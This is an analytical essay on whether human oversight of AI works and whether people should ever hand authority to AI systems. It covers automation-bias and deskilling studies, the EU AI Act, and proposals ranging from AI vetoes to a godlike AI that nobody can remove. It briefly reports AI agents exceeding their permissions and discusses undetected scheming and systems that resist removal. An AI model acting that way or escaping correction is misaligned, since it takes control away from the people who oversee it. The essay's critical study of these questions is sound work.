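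In the first experiment, the 121 people who worked alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. The 238 who had the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be correct and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong, a large effect (Cohen's *h* = 0.81). They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Access to it raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, although about half its answers were wrong.

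The 79.8 per cent overstates how much judgement people gave up. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that many people give unaided, and those who consulted it may have been the least sure. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a fairer measure, because the study randomised who had access and when the chatbot was wrong. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. But these questions were short and took only a little arithmetic to check, so they should have been easier to review than most real decisions.

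Having more time did not help people reject wrong answers. The 485 participants in the second experiment followed 74.6 per cent of the wrong chatbot answers they consulted when they had no time limit, and 72.3 per cent when they had 30 seconds a question. Money and feedback helped more in the third experiment, which had 450 participants. Those who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they were right, rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They still got only 45.5 per cent of questions right when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent when they had no chatbot.

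In the larger set of experiments that Berger and colleagues analysed, people made the opposite mistake and stuck to their own answers when the AI was right. One likely reason is that they had already formed an answer, while many of Shaw and Nave's participants may have asked the chatbot before forming one. Both groups were poor at distinguishing good advice from bad, so telling reviewers to be more sceptical could make them reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

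Training alone may not help much either. Sánchez cites a trial of 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who saw language model suggestions with errors deliberately inserted in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who saw suggestions without inserted errors. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

### Loss of skill

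A reviewer who defers to a system for long enough may lose the ability to judge without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths during colonoscopies (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, August 2025). In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the 648 colonoscopies they performed without the software, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

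The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre España that total colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, which could have left the doctors hurried or tired. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, he also doubted that doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. He suggested that they may have behaved differently when the software was off. A missed adenoma is just as bad for a patient whose doctor had the skill and didn't use it, but a hospital can correct a habit more easily than a lost skill.

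A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of patients before, 39.5 per cent with the software and 36.3 per cent afterwards. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. Between the first phase and the last, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

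The two studies may both be right, because the effect may fade once doctors work alone again. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. But a hospital that uses the software permanently would not benefit from such a recovery. The Norwegian trial is also too small to exclude a loss, since its confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. All the doctors in both studies had learned to perform colonoscopies without AI, whereas doctors who train with it from the start may have no earlier skill to fall back on.

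### Power to act, and blame without it

Operators sometimes know that the machine is wrong and still can't stop it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software pushed the nose down when a faulty sensor indicated that the plane was about to stall. The pilots of a Lion Air flight in October 2018, whose manuals had not mentioned the software, countered it more than twenty times before they crashed. Five months later, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight cut power to the motor that the software used to move part of the tail, but they were flying too fast to move that part by hand and apparently turned the power back on. The two crashes killed 346 people.

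More often, reviewers can veto a decision but have good reasons not to. Hawkins describes how a cashier told his mother that a paperback cost more than a thousand dollars. When she called this absurd, the cashier shrugged and pointed at the screen. The cashier's job was to scan books and report prices, not to question them. Doctors have more authority, but they also face more legal risk. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis if she follows wrong advice, and may also be liable if she rejects advice that turns out to be correct. If her hospital also requires a written reason for every override but not for accepting the advice, accepting it is the safest choice for her.

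When such a system fails, the reviewer's signature makes her easy to blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the system and its makers.

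The aftermath of a death in Tempe, Arizona, partly fits this description. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Prosecutors brought no charges against the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because she had been watching a programme on her phone, but federal investigators also faulted Uber for failing to guard against the inattention that such monotonous work produces. The company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

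More cases may soon come from British hospitals. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Daniel Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims for the health service in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors to record their reasons whether they accept or reject a machine's recommendation. Doctors could then no longer avoid explaining themselves by accepting it, but writing down their reasons would take some of the time they need for reviewing.

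### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

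On paper, these articles cover most of what the doctor needs. But they set no minimum time for each decision and no share of errors that an overseer must catch, and the Act exempts purely military systems. The articles also don't apply yet. For stand-alone uses such as hiring, an amendment that entered into force in July postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, which includes most medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

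Sánchez warns that someone can satisfy a requirement for human oversight by signing off on a recommendation without examining it. A court might rule that this doesn't satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee systems "effectively", but no court can apply the article before the end of 2027.

In a 2022 article, Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise algorithms that governments should not be using. A promise of human review reassures the public, and officials and vendors can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

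Defenders of such rules can rightly reply that, once an agency has decided to use an algorithm, a reviewer who catches one error in five is better than none. Green's concern is that the promise of review influences that decision. Suppose an agency's staff make 70 errors in 1,000 cases and an algorithm would make 100, but ministers approve the algorithm because a person will check its decisions. If the reviewer catches 20 errors and introduces none, 80 remain, 10 more than the staff made. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to let the public examine both before adoption. His proposal is compatible with Article 14 and would add the performance test that the article lacks.

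### Designs that help

Some arrangements pass such a test. The court reviewers described earlier caught most of an AI's wrong recommendations while checking cases against a list of legal requirements. With a list, a reviewer can check each point against the documents, whereas a doctor given a fluent diagnosis may have to repeat the whole analysis.

Reviewers can also spend their time on fewer, harder cases. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but in a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, software scored each mammogram for risk, and only those with the highest scores were read by two radiologists. The rest were read by one. Sánchez reports that this reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common than with standard reading, so the smaller workload doesn't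 seem to have made radiologists miss more cancers. The radiologists could also see where the software had marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from redistributing their attention. It also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

People miss errors partly because errors are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Airports try to counter this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage and telling screeners whether they spotted them. Elin Bahner and colleagues tested a similar approach in 2008 with 24 people who used an automated adviser to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial plant. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later recommendations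 more thoroughly, though some still accepted wrong ones. Planted errors may also have helped Shaw and Nave's paid participants, who had immediate feedback on each wrong answer, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the money.

Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills, as The Straits Times notes. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that most could still control the aircraft well by hand. With the automation off, the pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next. Hospitals that want doctors to remain able to overrule a diagnostic system should therefore have them make whole diagnoses without it, not just practise reading scans.

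These measures all cost money, and some reduce the savings the machine was meant to bring. A hospital that has doctors diagnose every tenth patient unaided loses the machine's help with those patients, unless it compares the doctors' diagnoses with the machine's before treatment. A company may decide that such measures are too expensive, but it should then say that its system decides alone.

### Telling a real veto from a nominal one

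As Sánchez points out, a reviewer who almost never overrides a system may be inattentive, or the system may almost never be wrong. Counting overrides therefore won't show whether a veto works. A hospital could find out by inserting 50 deliberately bad decisions into a doctor's normal work over several months, with someone ready to stop any she misses before they reach a patient. If she rejects 40 of them and seldom rejects good decisions, she has the time, information, skill and willingness that her veto requires. If she rejects ten, the hospital should judge the system as though it acted alone. To test whether she has the power to stop a decision, the hospital can let some of her cancellations go through the usual process and check whether the porters stop.

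The method works only if somebody knows that the inserted decisions are bad. For a bed allocation, senior doctors can agree on some clear mistakes. For a plan whose reasoning nobody can follow, testers could insert crude errors but not the subtle ones that matter most, so a good score would be weak evidence that the reviewer can catch those.

A doctor who can't understand an AI system's plan for allocating hospital beds could still refuse to let it go ahead until someone had checked it by other means. This veto works if nothing happens without her approval and the hospital can safely wait. She may be able to cancel one transfer tonight, but nobody can safely suspend the system that booked it if the hospital would need three days to go back to allocating beds by hand.

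## The case for giving AI systems authority

A veto leaves the final decision with a person, at least formally. Some writers think people could one day be right to give up that veto. Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover* (2026) makes their case. Alexander thinks human interests come first, and that aligned AI systems might serve those interests best from positions of control. He rejects successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI systems to replace humanity.

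### The state as a service

Alexander suspects that handing authority to AI sounds wrong mainly to people who see the state as the expression of a nation and take pride in having one of their own at the top. He prefers what he calls the liberal outlook, on which the state exists to help individuals pursue their goals by supplying public order, coordination and redistribution. Cities will use robots to collect rubbish if robots do it more safely and cleanly. Political leaders, including presidents, are supposed to be public servants too, so the same reasoning would allow robot legislators if they supplied order better.

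But rubbish collectors work for a council, which decides how often they come and can replace them. Legislators decide which services to provide and who pays for them, and they answer only to voters. The analogy therefore works best if voters can still dismiss the machines. Alexander's account of his opponents is also too narrow. Amodei's case against autocracy would apply just as well to a dictator from one's own country, so it has nothing to do with national pride.

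### Rule by a few people with obedient machines

Another of Alexander's arguments requires only that machines be safer than the few people who would otherwise command them, not that they govern better than people in general. He thinks democracy survives because even would-be tyrants need workers to run the economy and soldiers to enforce their orders. AI soldiers that obeyed whoever held the codes would not refuse orders as an elite KGB unit did in August 1991, when it would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

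*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes the same dependence from the dictator's side. Capable generals are best placed to stage a coup, so dictators tend to promote loyal mediocrities and end up with badly governed states. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could help autocrats avoid this trade-off by monitoring or replacing their subordinates.

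Alexander finds nobody who could safely command an AI army. A president with sole command could seize power at any time. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve each order, they could seize power together. Requiring most voters to approve every order would prevent this, but he doubts any country would adopt such a rule.

Alexander considers requiring consent from a handful of officials or from the whole electorate, but nothing in between. If three officials each had a 10 per cent chance of joining a coup, and their choices were independent, the chance that all three would join would be one in a thousand. For nine officials, it would be one in a billion. Real officials' choices are not independent, because officials share parties and appoint one another, and if all nine had to consent, any one of them could paralyse the army during an invasion.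 Still, a country could require the consent of 200 people out of 300 chosen by lot, which would be far harder to corrupt than three officials and far quicker than a referendum. *Liberty by Design* proposes another alternative, in which legislatures and courts use AI to watch how government and industry use AI, while people stay in charge. Alexander has shown that existing safeguards might fail, but not that the only replacement is to give machines authority of their own.

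### Five arrangements

Alexander describes five ways of giving AI systems authority, from the weakest to the strongest.

Alexander's answer to the problem of the army is Kemalist AI, in which AI soldiers are loyal to democracy rather than to any person or group. People still elect leaders, who make the laws and command the army. The machines decide only whether an order is compatible with democracy. Voters can still remove a government, but no government can change the machines' loyalty, because the safeguard would then be worthless. Alexander calls this arrangement more final than today's reliance on human soldiers.

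Even this limited role could be decisive. Suppose a president loses an election by 200,000 votes, claims fraud and orders the AI troops to seize the ballots. The troops must judge whether there was fraud, and in effect who won, to decide whether to obey. Soldiers can sincerely believe in a republic and still be wrong about what it requires. The Turkish army, to which the name presumably refers, long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and the first junta hanged the former prime minister Adnan Menderes.

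In *President Claude*, Alexander imagines that a constitutional amendment lets an AI system run for president, and that a perfectly aligned "Claude 10" stands against four well-known American politicians. It can't lie, wants nothing for itself, consults those wiser than it is and agrees with the voter more than its rivals do. Alexander asks why anyone would vote against it. If it won, it would hold the powers of a president, and people could take them back at the next election. Electing it would therefore be delegation, provided elections remained real contests. But an AI president more persuasive than any human challenger might never lose an election, whether or not it deserved to win.

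In the Parliament of Angels, every voter has an AI representative, which she trains with essays, a questionnaire or the name of a commentator she mostly agrees with. It then votes as she would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate with everyone else's representatives. Alexander wants to combine the strengths of elected legislatures, which have time to study bills, with those of referendums, which politicians can't corrupt. In California, he says, interest groups try to slip through measures that spend almost nothing on their advertised purpose and billions on the group, but an AI representative would read each measure in full.

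This arrangement gives voters the most direct way to take power back, because they can override their representatives on any issue. Suppose a bill is passing by 52 per cent to 48. If 3 per cent of voters read it and switch from yes to no, it fails. But if every representative runs on the same model, one shared error could move a third of the votes, and a few attentive voters couldn't correct it.

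The Night Watchman takes its name from the night-watchman state of political theory, which protects people from violence and does little else. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a separate proposal, develops a version for superintelligence. The system would keep the peace between countries and leave ordinary crime to them. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the system would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed and, if that failed, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Governments would decide everything else. However, a system strong enough to disarm Russia could also stop anyone who tried to remove it, so people could take this power back only if its makers had designed it to let them. The system would also have to decide what counts as an attack, such as whether a country attacks its neighbour by damming a river the neighbour depends on.

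Alexander calls the last arrangement God. According to Teslo, who thinks Alexander favours it, people would first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, then ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". The system would then decide everything, and people would regain power only if it chose to return it. A defender could say that a fully aligned system would return power if people really wanted it. That may be true, but people would still be relying on its goodwill.

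Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, compares Alexander's prompt with a 2023 Anthropic slide about a "utopia ruled by God in a box". The difference is that a god in a box has somebody outside who controls the box.

### Lives saved and human misrule

People who defend machine authority often begin with self-driving cars. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and his colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human driving in the same cities and reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. That distance is too short to compare deaths, because Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death on the road. But if driverless cars could prevent 80 per cent of the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year, refusing to hand driving over to them would lead to about 32,000 avoidable deaths a year.

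A similar argument about government depends on how badly people govern. Alexander thinks many current politicians are very bad, and asks readers to mourn the deaths, poverty and crime that better ones would have prevented. He thinks another fifty years of decline at the recent rate would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, gives further reasons to expect AI systems to make better decisions than people. He argues that evolution did not select humans for morality, whereas developers build AI systems with moral aims and could in principle make them as compassionate or honest as they like. He also argues that superintelligent systems would better understand hard questions, such as how to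 divide the resources of space without wasting them in competition, and that some threats may develop too fast for any human government to respond. He thinks Claude is not yet coherent enough to be president, but says that if it were, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

His evidence is that chatbots give more reasonable answers to high-stakes questions than most people do. But those answers are advice, and giving good advice is easier than governing. A chatbot that says sensible things about a war has not had to hold a coalition together or act on generals' false reports. Governments also have no agreed measure of success like the crash count for cars. A city that cuts its speed limit to 20 miles an hour will save lives and lengthen millions of journeys, and Waymo's record doesn't show whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Waymo's passengers also still choose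 their destination. The argument from lives saved is therefore strong for driving and other tasks with an agreed measure of success, but much weaker for making laws.

### A staged handover

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, would postpone any handover until developers have had years to prepare. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues wrote it as a recommendation, which they call Plan A, rather than a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal. The two countries regulate frontier AI together, so that neither has to fear the other will cut corners and race ahead. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say the extra decade is meant to give people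 time to solve alignment, spread the benefits of AI and keep power out of a few hands. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team believes people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but not prevent it.

*AI 2040* places the handover in its epilogue. In an online discussion of the plan, one of its authors wrote that by then people should mostly be handing off to AI systems, which might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all the remaining problems. The author conceded that making them this good might be very difficult and might not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The plan describes the delay in detail but is much vaguer about how anyone would know that it had lasted long enough.

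Bentham's Bulldog is more specific. Before giving AI systems most critical decisions, he would require:

- strong evidence that they aren't secretly scheming
- real ability at philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge
- willingness to revise their values in response to new evidence
- preferences that stay consistent unless there is a good reason to change them
- an immense intellectual advantage over people
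- a record of good decisions where less was at stake, such as running a company

People would then consult AI on high-stakes decisions for a while before handing those decisions over to it. He expects much of the change to be gradual, but with some distinct steps, such as giving AI systems control of the legal system.

Two of these conditions are in tension. Suppose people inspect a system in 2040, approve of its values and give it authority. By 2045 it has changed its values in response to a moral argument, as Bentham's Bulldog thinks it should be able to. The inspection covered only the old values, and people no longer have the power to act on a new inspection. Alexander avoids this problem as long as his systems serve human interests as people understand them. But a system that could never change its values would fix the moral views of the people who built it, which Bentham's Bulldog considers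 one of the worst outcomes.

### Raz's account of authority

Joseph Raz, whose theory Zagzebski adapted for beliefs, set out the principle behind these arguments in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that a person normally has a duty to obey a directive if she is likely to act better on the reasons she already has by following it than by judging for herself. Those reasons include whatever she ought to care about, such as her neighbours' safety.

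Suppose a flood is approaching a coastal town, and an AI system tells each household when to leave and by which road. Everyone wants to get out alive, but if each family took the nearest road, the traffic would jam and people would drown. No family can work out the best plan alone. A family told to wait 40 minutes and take the longer road would act on its own reasons better by obeying than by relying on its own judgement. On Raz's account, the order therefore binds the family, whether it comes from a fire chief or a machine, and whether or not the family voted for either.

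Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. An AI system might predict more accurately than a woman which of two men would make her happy, but she would have no duty to marry the man it chose. Much of the disagreement about handing decisions to AI systems is about whether a people's choice of its own laws is more like choosing whom to marry or more like an evacuation, where deciding well matters more.

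Raz's account supports the stronger arrangements less than the weaker ones, because it justifies authority separately for each person and subject. He held that a government's authority can cover some people and subjects and not others, and that governments usually claim more authority than they have. An expert on drug safety may have no reason to defer to the government about drugs, though she should still obey its traffic rules. Similarly, skill at planning evacuations would give an AI system no authority over the retirement age. If people later became better than the system at planning evacuations, it would lose its authority over them. A system could earn authority over many separate subjects in this way, but the God arrangement gives it authority over all of them at once and permanently.

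### Whether anyone could know that a system is aligned

Raz added in a 2006 article that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they can't use it to act better. A machine that governed perfectly would therefore lack legitimate authority if nobody had good reason to expect it to govern that way. Teslo asks how people could ever determine that an AI was benevolent, which the God arrangement assumes they have already done.

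Bentham's Bulldog would accept either of two things as evidence that a system can be trusted: consistently friendly behaviour in important situations where it could have misbehaved, or a thorough inspection of its motives. Existing methods of inspection can find faults but can't rule them out. Behaviour is also weak evidence. A system might run companies through 10,000 major decisions without a disaster, but somebody could still have switched it off each time. The only way to test how it would behave when nobody could switch it off is to give it that power.

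Recent experience is not reassuring. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly exceeded their permissions during 2026.

Defenders of giving AI systems authority can reply that nobody proves a human leader's character either. Voters choose presidents after a few debates, and generals have staged coups after decades of loyal service. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty, but human rulers die, fall ill and depend on others, so their mistakes eventually end. An AI system that would rule permanently should have to meet a higher standard of evidence than a leader who must leave office in four years.

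Alexander also argues that refusing has its own risks, because only one would-be dictator would have to succeed. Suppose a handover has a one-off 10 per cent chance of putting a badly aligned system in charge, and human command of AI armies has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending in permanent dictatorship. The risk of dictatorship within *t* years is then 1 − 0.99ᵗ. It reaches 10.5 per cent after eleven years, so the handover would have been safer, and 63 per cent after a century.

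The same figures can justify a long delay before any handover. Waiting five years would carry a 4.9 per cent risk of dictatorship, but it would still be better than an immediate handover if research in those years cut the risk of misalignment from 10 per cent to below about 5.4 per cent. At that level, the chance of a good outcome after waiting would be 0.951 × 0.946, or about 0.9, the same as for an immediate handover. Nobody knows the real figures, and the two disasters may not be equally bad, since a badly aligned superintelligence might kill everyone. If the system's values could drift after the handover, the risk from the system would also grow each year. Alexander's argument therefore can't establish whether or when to hand over until someone can estimate how reliable alignment is.

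According to Mowshowitz in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause as the best plan but thinks it probably won't happen, so he also wants people to prepare for a race. On that forecast, developers will probably have much less time to check a system than *AI 2040* would give them.

### A common good or only rival ones

Even a perfectly obedient AI system has to be given aims, and people share only some of them. Almost everyone wants clean water and no nuclear war, and a government that provided both would give nearly all its citizens something they have reason to want. But people disagree about abortion, immigration and the retirement age, and would still disagree if they had all the facts.

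Philosophers disagree just as deeply about what would make the distant future good. Totalists want the largest possible sum of welfare. Critical-level theorists think that adding a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose one future has 10 billion people with a welfare of 80 each, and another has 1,000 billion people with a welfare of 2. The totals are 800 billion and 2,000 billion, so a totalist prefers the second. With a threshold of 10, the first future is worth 10 billion × 70 = 700 billion, and the second 1,000 billion × (−8) = −8,000 billion. A critical-level theorist with that threshold therefore prefers the first, and considers the second worse than a future with no people.

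Bentham's Bulldog sees disagreements about population ethics as a reason to hand decisions to AI systems. He argues that people are unlikely to find the right answer by themselves and would probably ignore it if a machine told them. If there is no right answer, a system could negotiate a compromise between the theories that people would hold after careful reflection. He imagines that half would become totalists, 30 per cent would hold that only people who will exist anyway matter, and 20 per cent would hold a critical-level view. The system would then act as a parliament with seats in those proportions. He also suggests dividing space so that current human values govern the nearby part and AI systems elsewhere aim for the greatest value.

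Dividing resources can settle a dispute when there is plenty to divide, so a rich enough civilisation could give both traditional farmers and builders of vast computers most of what they want. But it can't settle a dispute over a law that must either allow or forbid something everywhere, and somebody has to decide which disputes can be settled by division. The machine also makes the forecast of what people would believe after reflection. If it assigned a woman to the totalists and she objected that she wasn't one, it could answer that she would be if she had thought harder.

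Bentham's Bulldog expects the objection that handing authority to AI systems would disenfranchise people. He replies that on some plausible views the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them, and that the present course may disenfranchise far more beings, because it could leave digital minds without rights. Giving those minds the vote is one of his preferred routes to handover. If a country of 300 million people had 3 billion digital citizens, the people would have about 9 per cent of the votes. He considers this clearly liberal, because it would give rights to beings whose welfare matters. But people alive today would choose how many digital citizens to create and what those citizens would want, so whoever created them could decide every election.

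### Who would choose the system's values

At present, AI companies choose their systems' values. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, from the newsletter Obsolete, reports that Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its values. The article objects that Anthropic alone decides what to do with such advice, and that nobody asked the participants whether to build the system at all. In February Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that representative governments might one day contribute to the constitution, but that he would not involve them yet because legislatures are so slow. In September he told CBS that some combination of elected governments might need to exercise joint oversight.

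Alexander's weaker arrangements reduce this problem. Kemalist AI needs only procedural values, such as respecting elections and refusing to help with coups, which people who disagree about taxes can still agree on. In the Parliament of Angels, each voter supplies her own values. Both arrangements still depend on whoever trains the underlying model. A developer who made every AI representative slightly more favourable to his company could swing close votes for years, and voters would see only that their representatives had been persuaded. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that systems able to reflect will correct such errors in their starting values, but the systems' makers also choose how they reflect and which arguments they find convincing.

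In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement and promised that it would make government tenders completely free of corruption. Diella had begun that January as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website. Rama said that the ministries would hand decisions about tenders to Diella step by step. His reasoning was a small-scale version of the argument from misrule, since a program has no relatives to favour and nothing to gain from a bribe.

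Diella had no legal authority of its own, however. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, and the government did not explain at the time who would supervise its decisions or how it would prevent manipulation. In October Rama joked that Diella was pregnant with 83 children, meaning an AI assistant for each of his party's members of parliament. These assistants would keep records for the members, which is clerical work and involves far less authority than awarding contracts.

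That December, anti-corruption prosecutors obtained house arrest for the head and deputy head of the state agency that developed Diella, on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations were unproven and concerned the agency's own contracts, not tampering with Diella. But Albanians who hoped a machine would free them from corrupt officials still depended on officials to build it, write its criteria and change its code.

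## The case for keeping authority even when machines decide better

Better engineers and more honest officials could, in principle, remove the doubts about a system like Diella. Suppose they did so on a far larger scale, with an AI system that was aligned, that everybody had good grounds for believing was aligned, and that made better laws than any parliament. If good decisions are all that matters in government, parliament should hand lawmaking over to the system. Anyone who wants parliament to keep making laws has to show that something else matters too.

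### Skill and the right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund calls rule by those who know best "epistocracy". In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them. But he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", denying only that better judgment entitles those people to command everyone else.

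Estlund holds that nobody may rightfully force others to obey for reasons that some of them could reasonably reject. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes. Graduates may well know more about politics on average than farm workers, but a farm worker could reasonably object that graduates may share an unidentified bias that outweighs their knowledge. She could raise the same objection to an AI system that a company in San Francisco trained on text that few farm workers wrote.

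But her complaint is about the quality of the machine's judgement, and the supposition here is that the machine decides better than people do. If the evidence for the machine became so strong that no reasonable person could doubt it, Estlund's principle would no longer exclude machine government. He also thinks democracy has authority partly because it does better than chance, so skill matters even on his view. His objection holds for as long as reasonable people disagree about what a good decision is. They could disagree forever about the retirement age but agree fairly soon about flood warnings.

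People already obey experts whom nobody elected. The Bank of England committee that sets interest rates can put a builder out of work, and its members hold their seats largely because of their knowledge of the economy. But Parliament gave the committee its powers in 1998 and could abolish it with another Act, and the government sets its inflation target. An AI system could set interest rates on the same terms without breaching Estlund's principle, because its authority would come from Parliament and its skill would only be the reason for choosing it.

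Juries are a reason to doubt that accuracy alone should settle who decides. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #191* that a society that wanted accuracy would not use ordinary juries, because judges are more accurate. Juries exist to check the state and protect the innocent. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict the Quaker William Penn of unlawful assembly for preaching in the street. The court fined the jurors and jailed those who wouldn't pay, until a higher judge ruled that no court may punish jurors for their verdict. A machine that applied the law of the time accurately might well have convicted Penn. Mowshowitz would keep human jurors and let them question an AI system, whose answers they could override only by a deliberate choice.

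A defender of AI juries could reply that a system trained to value liberty would have acquitted Penn too. But the economist Robin Hanson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries that powerful people will press the companies that make such systems to bias them. A vengeful king would then have to pressure only one company instead of twelve stubborn jurors. This is a good reason to keep human juries today, but it wouldn't apply to a system that nobody could corrupt.

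Amodei's analogy between autocracy and AI government holds only in part. People object to autocrats for stealing, jailing their critics and promoting flatterers who hide bad news, and an aligned machine would do none of this. To use the analogy against AI government, one needs an objection to *good* autocrats. Mill gave one in 1861, when he asked about life under a perfect despot, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" He thought people with no say in their common affairs would stop thinking about them and end up caring about little beyond their own households.

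The loss may be smaller than Mill feared, since most citizens of democracies take little part in government beyond voting every few years. A machine government could also leave towns, schools and clubs to run themselves. But anyone who proposes this accepts Mill's point for the affairs in which people take most part, because people would keep authority over them.

### A kind master

Philip Pettit objects to good autocrats regardless of their effect on anyone's character. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if he never does. An enslaved man whose kind master lets him go where he likes still depends on the master's goodwill, so he has reason to flatter him and be careful what he says. Pettit calls this condition domination. He later illustrated it with Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, in which Nora can do almost anything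 she likes, but only because her husband Torvald allows it.

An AI system that governs well and that nobody can remove seems to be in Torvald's position. For centuries, people might live under it exactly as they wished, but only with its permission.

In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a *New York Times* column in Bulgarian translation, Ezra Klein offers Americans a bargain. If they press a red button, China becomes the world's leading power, so far ahead that Americans can barely make sense of what happens at the frontier of science and the economy. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever, and may not have to work. They can never get control back. With comforts this large, anyone who still refuses must value control highly, except for some Americans who would refuse out of rivalry with China. Klein says that AI visionaries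 picture an even more extreme version, with AI in China's place.

Pettit doesn't object to all power over people. Suppose a man who drinks too much gives his sister the key to his drinks cabinet and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. If he begs for it at midnight and she refuses, she interferes with him but doesn't dominate him, because she is acting on terms that he set and can change within a day. If he had told her never to return it, whatever he said later, he would have made her his master. Voters who appoint an AI system for four years are like the man who set a day's notice, because they can take back the power they gave.

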